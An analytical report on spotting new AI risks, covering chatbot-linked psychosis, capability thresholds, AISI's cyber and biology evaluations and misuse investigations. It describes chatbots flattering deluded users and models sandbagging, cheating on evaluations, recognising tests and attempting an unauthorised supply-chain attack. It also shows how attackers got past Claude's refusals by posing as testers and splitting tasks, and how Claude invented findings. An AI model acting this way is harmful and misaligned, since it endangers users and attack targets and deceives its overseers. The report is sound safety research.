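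| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The order of these five means very little, because only 0.05 points on a five-point scale separate the top from the bottom. The experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, while participants in forecasting tournaments put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of catastrophe, since one tournament required 800 million deaths. But Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than skilled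 forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

The experts agreed most about who was exposed and who should act. Saeri and colleagues counted a consensus on these questions only if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and more than 60% matched it exactly. By that rule, the panel often agreed that users and the public were highly vulnerable and that the developers of general-purpose AI bore most of the responsibility. The experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were. When they each chose three top concerns from the full list, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared in only 26.8% of the answers.

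Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, recommends treating expert surveys as evidence of what people currently believe, not as calibrated forecasts. That seems right here, though the written reasons make this study more useful than a bare poll. Its more basic limitation for finding new risks is that the experts ranked a list someone else had written. "Overreliance and unsafe use", the category closest to the chatbot harms discussed below, came 20th by severity but eighth among top concerns. The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm but did not include mental health.

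### Whether scans find the right things

A decade after the first conservation scan, Sutherland and several colleagues returned to its 15 topics. They reviewed the evidence on each, counted how often scientific papers and news stories mentioned it, and used a Delphi-style process to score how much its importance had changed. Five topics had clearly grown, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones to collect environmental data. Six had developed moderately, one had had little effect and three had not emerged. Counting the moderate ones as successes gives 11 out of 15, or 73%.

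The topics were not obvious choices at the time. In a 2010 survey of global conservation organisations, 77% had not heard of microplastics as an issue and 54% had not heard of synthetic meat. The scan's annual budget was only £9,000, so a few topics that come to nothing do no harm.

Still, 73% is the share of chosen topics that grew, not the share of important topics that the scanners named. Calculating the latter would require a list of everything that became important to conservation by 2018, and nobody has made one. The scan also had no comparison group. The rejected submissions would make a good one, because if 60% of them had also grown, the scoring rounds would have added little. The people who ran the scan also helped to assess it, and publishing a topic may itself have drawn attention to it.

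*Predictive value of horizon scanning for future scenarios* (Washida and Yahata, 2020) found a predictive value of just over 40%. This isn't comparable with the 73% figure for topics, since more can turn out wrong in a scenario than in a topic. Together, though, the two figures suggest that scanning predicts better than its critics might fear but less well than 73% implies.

These results apply only partly to AI. Microplastics were already in the sea in 2009, so the scanners had to notice a neglected problem rather than predict a new one. They also had years to do so, whereas an AI product can reach hundreds of millions of people before the next annual scan. Sutherland and Ockendon report that they struggled to find participants who understood new technologies well. People scanning for AI risks are likely to have the opposite problem, with plenty of technologists and too few psychiatrists,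 bank investigators or schoolteachers. The most transferable lesson is probably that specific issues, such as lionfish invading the Atlantic, work better than broad ones.

### The warning about chatbots and delusions

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, experimented with ChatGPT after its release in late 2022. The experience left him with a gut feeling that chatbots could be risky for people prone to delusions, which are false beliefs held despite clear evidence against them. He said so in an August 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*.

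According to the psychology news site PsyPost, he argued that talking to something that seems alive, while knowing it is a machine, could set off psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) in predisposed people, especially when the chatbot agrees with far-fetched ideas. He gave hypothetical examples, such as a user convinced that a foreign intelligence agency was spying through the chatbot. There were no verified cases. He urged clinicians to learn about the technology so that they would recognise the symptoms.

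This warning was usable because it specified who was at risk, the harm and what the AI would contribute, and included instructions for a particular group. It lacked a date and any data, and a panel could reasonably have classified it as speculation.

Østergaard then began to hear from chatbot users and, more often, their relatives, and press reports followed. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he discusses two reported cases that ended in deaths. *Rolling Stone* wrote about a 35-year-old man with severe mental illness who believed he had contacted a sentient being called Juliet through ChatGPT. In August 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* described a 56-year-old whose paranoid beliefs ChatGPT appeared to have confirmed. By July 2025, Østergaard had written a second editorial, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork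 to Emerging Cases*.

One family alleged in a lawsuit that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to take his own life, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. The allegation doesn't establish what happened, but a lawsuit can force a company to produce records that outsiders would not otherwise see.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) uses the company's own records to estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people.

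In the same post, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests, which already covered suicide and self-harm. The company had therefore not been routinely testing for the danger Østergaard had described two years earlier. Once OpenAI wrote a test for it, the problem was easy to see. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for the updated model. OpenAI chose hard cases and scored them automatically, so neither figure describes ordinary use, but a similar test would have been possible in 2023.

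### Who could have seen it first

The newest evidence changes the known order of events. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They judged that chatbot use had made psychosis worse in 28 of these patients. Clinicians documented four of the cases before OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024 and 24 afterward.

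Grabo's rule of dating evidence by when it happened, not by when somebody reported it, is useful here.

| Evidence | In existence | Public | Who could have seen it earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Østergaard's argument | August 2023 | August 2023 | Nobody |
| Messages from users and relatives | From 2023 | 2025 | Østergaard |
| The earliest Vanderbilt cases | By May 2024 | October 2026 | The patients' own clinicians |
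| Users' conversations with ChatGPT | From late 2022 | October 2025, as estimates | OpenAI |

If Bergson and colleagues classified those four patients correctly, the first verified harm came at most nine months after Østergaard's warning. There may have been no lead time at all, because the records they searched go back to December 2022. Someone relying on the 2025 press reports would put the lead time at about two years.

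Individual clinicians were poorly placed to spot the pattern, since one patient talking about ChatGPT is easy to dismiss. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that Vanderbilt's clinicians eventually noticed a rise in such patients, and that this led to the search. A hospital could have run such a search much sooner. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, which Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard posted in November 2025, draws on a search of clinical notes in Denmark that needed only the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT".

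Many countries also lack an established way to share such observations. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### Whether chatbots cause the crises

The Danish team found 38 patients for whom chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences, most often worse or more firmly held delusions. The team had screened the records of nearly 54,000 people, according to Aarhus University's *New research*, so the rate was about one patient in 1,400, compared with one in 7,700 at Vanderbilt. The Danish team counted any kind of harm to mental health, while Bergson and colleagues required a diagnosis of psychosis. Both figures are probably undercounts, because they include only patients whose clinicians asked about chatbots and wrote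 down the answer.

Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% converges with OpenAI's estimates, but the agreement is weak. Their figure is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's 0.07% is a share of everyone who used ChatGPT in a given week. OpenAI also acknowledges that it must tolerate some false positives to detect such rare conversations. At ChatGPT's size, wrongly flagging one user in 2,000 would produce 400,000 false positives a week.

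Chatbots may not be causing these crises. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are psychotic or suicidal, and some of them will talk to a chatbot about it. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* points out that people with psychosis have drawn the technology of the day into their delusions for more than a century. People in a first episode often used to look up their strange experiences on search engines, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, and may now ask chatbots instead. This could explain why 61% of the 28 patients at Vanderbilt were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of psychotic patients whose chatbot use was harmless.

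The argument that chatbots cause delusions starts from the fact that a chatbot, unlike a radio, answers the user. Companies train chatbots partly on users' approval, which has made them *sycophantic*, meaning inclined to agree with and flatter users. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on an analysis of real conversations in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. Østergaard is "quite certain" that the relationship is causal, though he adds that his opinion is uninteresting until somebody tests it.

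A third position is that both sides are partly right. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerability and a chatbot's sycophancy act on each other. Someone who is becoming ill turns to a chatbot, the chatbot agrees with them, and they get worse. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a patient who fits this account. Drugs had brought on his episode, but the chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

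From the Vanderbilt records, Bergson and colleagues judged that chatbots had worsened existing symptoms in 18 of 28 patients and had caused new symptoms in only three, all previously healthy. In six more, the AI had become the subject of the delusion. Most of the 28 had a psychiatric history, and 25 had already taken psychiatric medication.

How far the risk has arrived therefore depends on the claim. Chat logs are direct evidence that chatbots confirm real users' delusions. This has probably made some ill people worse. Clinicians in two countries independently reached that view, though they could not know how the same patients would have fared without a chatbot. The claim that chatbots drive healthy people into psychosis rests on a handful of cases. The review *The Parallel Consultation* is more skeptical, concluding that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make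 it worse. That is correct if the standard is proof, but it would be a poor reason to delay making chatbots less agreeable to people in crisis.

Changes in the models may help settle the question. GPT-4o was notably sycophantic, and 86% of the Vanderbilt cases date from after its release. But those months make up more than half of the period studied, and far more people were using chatbots by then. Simulations suggest that the later GPT-5.2 Instant is more likely to challenge a delusional premise. If sycophancy causes harm, new cases per user should fall as people move to models like that one, but if chatbots merely attract people who are already ill, the rate should stay about the same. Researchers would have to account for the growing number of psychiatrists who ask their patients about chatbots, which by itself will raise the number of recorded cases.

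## Reading capability tests as advance notice

Capability tests can warn of a danger while it is still hypothetical, whereas searching hospital records can reveal a harm only after patients have suffered it. But somebody must decide in advance what test result would count as a warning. Developers and governments do this by setting a *threshold*, a level of ability at which they would consider a model too dangerous to release without extra precautions. They test each new model and act if it crosses the threshold or if the tests can no longer rule out that it has.

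The wording "can no longer rule out" matters because tests are imprecise. A company that waited for proof that a model had crossed the threshold would treat every ambiguous result as a pass, and results are most likely to be ambiguous when a model is close to the threshold.

### What companies have promised

After the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, twelve AI companies published *frontier safety frameworks*, which set out how they will identify and manage catastrophic risks. The frameworks focus on a few categories, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

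Thresholds for biological weapons describe a kind of user and what a model would enable that user to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) distinguishes novices trying to recreate a known weapon from sophisticated users carrying out dangerous research. OpenAI classed GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, a summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting. A model may help a novice a great deal but a trained virologist very little, so the two need separate thresholds.

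*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power to describe a good threshold. Such a threshold pairs a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for safeguards, and a company whose model shows the sign must meet the standard or pause. For example, a company might promise that if a model doubles novices' success at a laboratory task, its safeguards will take expert attackers at least 40 hours to get around.

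The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) takes measurements of that kind by timing its own experts as they try to extract forbidden answers about biological misuse. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the experts needed 10 minutes to defeat one model's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat those of another model released six months later. They eventually succeeded against every system they tested.

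Few frameworks are that specific. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve against 65 criteria and found a median score of 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" with no way to measure severity. Several companies judged risk relative to their competitors, which could let all their standards fall together. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a company that wrote only that it "may consider" a pause could decline to pause without violating it.

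These scores are somewhat harsh, since aviation and nuclear power had decades of accidents to learn from. They also measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what the companies do. But a company that adopted the best practices already found across the twelve frameworks would score 54%, so the low scores are not just the result of an impossible standard.

Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers not already on their lists, which is the most serious gap for detecting new risks. Some chatbot users developed delusions, for example, but a framework with no threshold for psychological harm gives nobody a reason to test for them, and it doesn't require the company to add a threshold when psychiatrists start reporting cases after release. One remedy would be to require companies to write a test for a harm within weeks of receiving a certain number of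 credible outside reports about it.

### How AISI tracks hacking ability

Tracking how quickly models are approaching a capability threshold can give earlier notice than waiting for one to reach it. AISI has tested more than 30 leading systems since November 2023, and its series of hacking results is the most useful for this purpose.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method. AISI has a set of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. To test a model, AISI runs it on all the tasks and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve falls to 80%.

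Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, meaning that it would succeed four times out of five on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes.

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, or growth by a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or a factor of about 5.9 a year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin.

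Other groups have found similar rates. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from software tests by METR, a research non-profit. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking since 2024. All three series use METR's method, so they could share its flaws, but it would be surprising if they were all wrong about the direction.

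A date projected from a doubling time depends on which rate is assumed. Suppose a government wants to be ready before AI can complete 16-hour hacking tasks, and the best model has a horizon of two hours. The horizon must double three times, which would take 24 months at the older rate and about 14 months at the newer one.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much that calculation depends on the limit on tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens per attempt to 50 million, the horizon of the best models rose from roughly two hours to 14 hours. By that measurement, the government has less than a month left. The trend for models released over the past year also became about 60% steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months.

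The larger budget is more relevant to assessing the risk from attackers, because they can afford it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model.

AISI also runs longer exercises on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break through in many steps. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In AISI's 2026 tests, a later version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The same version of Mythos Preview completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before.

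The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders a second estimate of how long they have to prepare. In AISI's mid-2026 tests, the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026, so the current lag would put open-weight models of similar ability between August and November 2026. However, AISI warns against assuming that open models will match that jump in ability. In July, a preliminary assessment by AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, still trailed the leading US systems.

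The newest work listed by AISI examines what models do unasked as well as what they can do. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on, more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. By then an agent in one of AISI's own tests had already attempted a real attack of this kind against a public software project. In October AISI published an analysis of why the model involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had done so. The simulation results will help to compare future models, but AISI published them too late to warn of that incident.

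### Biological weapons: what experts expected

Tests of AI capabilities relevant to biological weapons are the best-studied example of capability tests used as a warning. Experts misjudged both the tests and what the results would mean.

The Virology Capabilities Test asks about problems in practical laboratory work. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that the test's creators wrote its 322 multiple-choice questions with 57 expert virologists. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of specialists on the test.

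For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters when an AI model would match the best of several teams of virologists on the test. Most thought it would take until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that o3 had already done it by April 2025. Most of the forecasts were therefore off by at least five years, even though the experts were unusually well qualified to answer the question.

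The same people estimated how much such a result would matter. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. If AI instead enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the estimate was 1.25%. It fell back to 0.4% if companies protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

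Someone who took these figures literally would have multiplied the risk by five in April 2025. Forecasters don't appear to have done so. In a later survey by the same institute, with a different and larger group, the median for a similar disaster in 2028 was again 0.3%. This may be because the two groups differed, or because matching virologists on a written test sounded more alarming as a hypothetical than it did once it had happened and nothing had followed. Either way, a forecast of the form "if the test result is X, the risk will be Y" should be checked again once X has happened.

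### The ASL-3 decision

Anthropic had to decide in May 2025, before anyone had run a large laboratory trial. As a precaution, it released Claude Opus 4 with the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included measures to prevent theft of the model and narrow measures to stop it from helping users with certain weapons-related tasks.

Part of the evidence came from the company's own trials, in which novices planned, with and without AI, how to acquire a biological weapon. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that these trials showed notable uplift and contributed to the decision. It also notes that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants. In groups that small, one unusually able person can shift the result.

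In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models had been "well below" the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The precautions were meant mainly for novices, so this does not show that they were unnecessary. The trials below give more direct evidence on whether novices could have used Opus 4 to do anything dangerous.

OpenAI, by contrast, lowered GPT-5's risk rating in the autumn after its release, even though employees kept finding problematic answers, according to The Decoder. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not obstruct health researchers by refusing too often. That is a legitimate concern, and new evidence might have justified a lower rating. But the company had set the threshold, run the tests and revised the rating itself, so outsiders had little way of knowing whether the danger or the company's standard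 had changed.

### Trials of novices with and without AI

AI helps novices considerably with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people new to complex biology, 47 of whom had a scientific or technical background. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use several leading models. They had up to 13 hours for the hardest problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that had expert scores, they also outscored experts who had used the internet without AI.

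AISI reports a similar effect for planning laboratory work. Non-experts who used AI to write an experimental protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one as people who had only the internet. Odds can make an effect sound larger than it is. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (odds of 1 to 4), 4.7 times those odds would mean a success rate of about 54% in the AI group. That is 2.7 times the internet group's rate, which is still a large effect.

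The non-profit Active Site then ran a trial to find out whether the advantage holds in a real laboratory, because high scores on biology tests had left that question open. METR (2026) published reflections on the trial by one of its researchers, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the results. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models. Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks chosen to model the skills involved in producing a virus. The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks.

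Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results before they were known. Thirty were "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
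| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Experts expected AI to take over five years longer than it did to match top virologists on a written test. A few months later, they expected it to be far more useful in the laboratory than it was. Virologists made the least accurate forecasts of the laboratory result. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, though the groups were small and the difference could be due to chance.

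The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to detect a moderate effect, so it does not show that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The forecasters had expected a factor of roughly 2.25 (27 ÷ 12), which is within that interval but near the top. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, although most of them failed to finish.

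Some of the reasons appear in the records. On one task, participants with AI ordered materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones, because the models often gave incorrect information. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think less of it, while those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

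The trial may have been easier or harder than a real attempt. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't need to obtain anything illegally or avoid attention, and the models' safety filters were switched off. But participants could not ask another person for help, and a determined group might keep trying for years. Half of the participants were studying biology-related subjects, so they did not quite represent the general public.

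AISI is more positive about the practical help AI gives. It reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used it more did better. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavier use and success on the one task where they could check. Even where heavier users do succeed more often, the keenest participants may both use AI more and work harder, so the randomised comparison is stronger evidence.

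The result changed the forecasters' estimates only slightly. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They estimated that the risk would be 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without. The trial therefore has some value as a warning, because the forecasters have said in advance how much a worse result would raise their estimates. But it needs repeating, because the participants used models from mid-2025 and the results appeared six months after the last session.

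### What people had attempted by late 2026

Evidence from actual use consists mainly of requests. According to The Decoder's summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT since summer 2025 how to build biological weapons or make poisons. Some received step-by-step guides that employees said a high school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not notify the authorities.

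The OECD's incident monitor lists the story as *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), but the entry's summary is AI-generated from press coverage, so it adds no independent confirmation. A request also doesn't establish intent, since curious teenagers, novelists and people testing the safeguards ask such questions too. Finding out how many users intended harm would require investigating the people behind the accounts.

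Anthropic's September 2026 report describes more advanced users. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* summarises five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could serve either medicine or weapons. In one, a researcher wanted help with a grant proposal for experiments that would make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and more dangerous. Claude's safeguards blocked the request. Anthropic later found that the researchers were using an outside platform that evaded its regional restrictions and automatically sent rejected requests to another company's model. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the authorities, but it does not allege that any of the researchers intended harm.

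None of these cases includes a confirmed weapon or victim. People have asked AI for help with biological weapons, as predicted. So far, tests have only partly demonstrated that AI can enable someone to make one, because the written results are strong but the laboratory results are weak. Anthropic's five cases also suggest that the novice trials may test the wrong people, since trained researchers already have the practical skills that the novices lacked. Anthropic does not extend its reassuring judgement about the 2025 models to its current ones.

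### Why scores can be too low or too high

A low score may only mean that the testers didn't get the best out of the model. Drawing out a model's full ability is called *elicitation*, and it can make a large difference. AISI spent two weeks improving the software and instructions around one leading model, which raised the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved setup also needed only about 13% as many tokens as the original to reach the same score. Criminals have far longer than two weeks to make such improvements, and they can share what works.

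Tests of a model working alone can also miss how it performs when a person uses it. AISI's report on models released up to October 2025 found that they struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks and rarely got past the early stages. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported the same year, the human operators could presumably help when the model got stuck, which AISI's test did not allow. Zhang and colleagues found that novices, by contrast, often did worse with AI than the AI did alone. A useful test of misuse therefore has to include people with roughly the skills of the expected attacker.

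A test becomes *saturated* when models get nearly everything right, after which it can't distinguish a good model from a much better one. Only six of AISI's hacking tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the smaller token budget. The model's true horizon could be slightly or far beyond what these tasks can measure. AISI is building harder tests, but a saturated test can fail to give warning when progress is fastest.

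Tests can also overstate what a model can do when their tasks are easier than real work. AISI's cyber ranges have no defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. Its tests of self-replication, in which a model must copy itself onto other computers, are also easier than the real task. The best models' success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025, but these tests used simplified versions of separate steps. The models were also better at early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at copying themselves and staying in place. Outside the tests, a model would have to complete the whole sequence without anyone noticing.

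Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Deliberately doing badly is called *sandbagging*, and AISI has confirmed that models can do it subtly when told to. By late 2025, AISI had not detected a model sandbagging without being told to. This is only modestly reassuring, because its detection methods became less accurate on complicated tasks, where sandbagging is hard to distinguish from a real mistake.

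Models can learn more about their test environment than testers might assume. In April 2026, AISI put an AI agent in a sealed test environment and asked what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite some precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. In July, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in every one of its hacking evaluations. Cheating probably makes a model look more capable than it is, while sandbagging makes it look less capable, so a tester who suspects both can't tell whether the score is too high or too low.

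More realistic tests would help with most of these problems, but they can also put outsiders at risk. AISI's supply-chain incident happened in a test with internet access, and the outsiders involved had not agreed to take part. The institute has since tightened its test environment's security. A more isolated environment protects outsiders, but it is easier for a model to recognise as a test and less like the conditions in which an attacker would use the model.

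## Looking for misuse in AI companies' own records

A company that hosts a popular model probably has real attackers among its customers, while testers have to imitate them. Every request passes through the company's servers, so the company can see what the user typed, how the model replied, and what tools the model used and when, along with account details such as a payment method and an IP address.

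An AI company usually can't see what a user does with a model's output. A log may show a model drafting a fraudulent email without showing whether anyone sent it or fell for it. Usage records are therefore good evidence that people are attempting misuse, but investigators usually need other evidence to show that the attempts succeeded.

### From a log to a finding

A large service handles too many conversations for people to read, so the search starts with *classifiers*, programs that score conversations for signs of prohibited use. Anthropic also uses probes, which check the model's internal activity for the same signs as it runs.

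Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day and hackers account for 1,000 of them. A classifier that catches 90% of the hackers' conversations and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 will produce 900 correct flags and about 100,000 false alarms. Many of the false alarms will come from security professionals, who do much of the same work as hackers but with the system owner's permission.

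Companies can also search for patterns without having staff read each conversation. A model writes a short summary of every conversation, leaving out personal details, and software groups similar summaries. Analysts then see only a description of each group and its size. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in 2024. Grouping can reveal a type of misuse that nobody had thought to write a classifier for. It is less effective at finding rare misuse, because a dozen conversations among millions may not form their own group.

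The next step is to find accounts that belong to the same people. These accounts may share payment details, working hours or oddly similar prompts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network. Its users sometimes generated batches of short comments, which then appeared on X and Telegram under accounts that seemed to belong to people in different parts of the world. Those accounts would have been hard to connect from X alone, but the ChatGPT records showed that their comments came from one source.

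Human investigators then try to work out what the accounts were for, which often takes them well beyond the company's records. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts. The posts promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel, whose website ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that made Russia look good. Investigators checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. ChatGPT had written none of the site's articles, so the usage records alone would have revealed only the promotion of a much larger operation.

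When investigators are confident enough, the company bans the accounts. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for violating its rules on cyberattacks between March 2025 and March 2026, or about 16 a week. A ban may stop an attack, but the company can no longer see what those users do next. Companies publish only a few cases in detail.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

The best-known case is the espionage operation used earlier to date the arrival of delegated cyberattacks. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into other organisations' systems.

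Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) explains how the operators got past the model's training to refuse such work. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked ordinary. The sustained activity eventually gave them away. At its peak, Claude was handling thousands of requests at several operations per second, a rate no person typing instructions could have kept up.

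Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The attackers had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, so most attempts either failed or left too little evidence to confirm.

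Anthropic estimated from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work by itself. This figure attracted the most attention. The operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from surveying a system to breaking into it and the choice of what data to take.

That percentage depends heavily on what is counted. Anthropic gives two examples from the campaign. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. People did between about 1% and 14% of the work in these examples when measured by time, but they made nearly all the decisions to go ahead. Anthropic also couldn't see any work that the operators did without Claude.

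Claude frequently overstated its findings to the attackers and sometimes invented data. For instance, it reported obtaining login details that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### The dispute over the evidence

Many security researchers were unimpressed, mainly because they couldn't check the story. Investigators who expose a hacking campaign normally publish *indicators of compromise*, traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can search for in their own systems. Anthropic published none, so organisations couldn't tell whether the same attackers had broken into their systems. Toby Murray's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025) contrasts this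 with the detailed indicators in a recent warning about Chinese espionage from the American cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs and doubted the claim about how much of the work the AI did.

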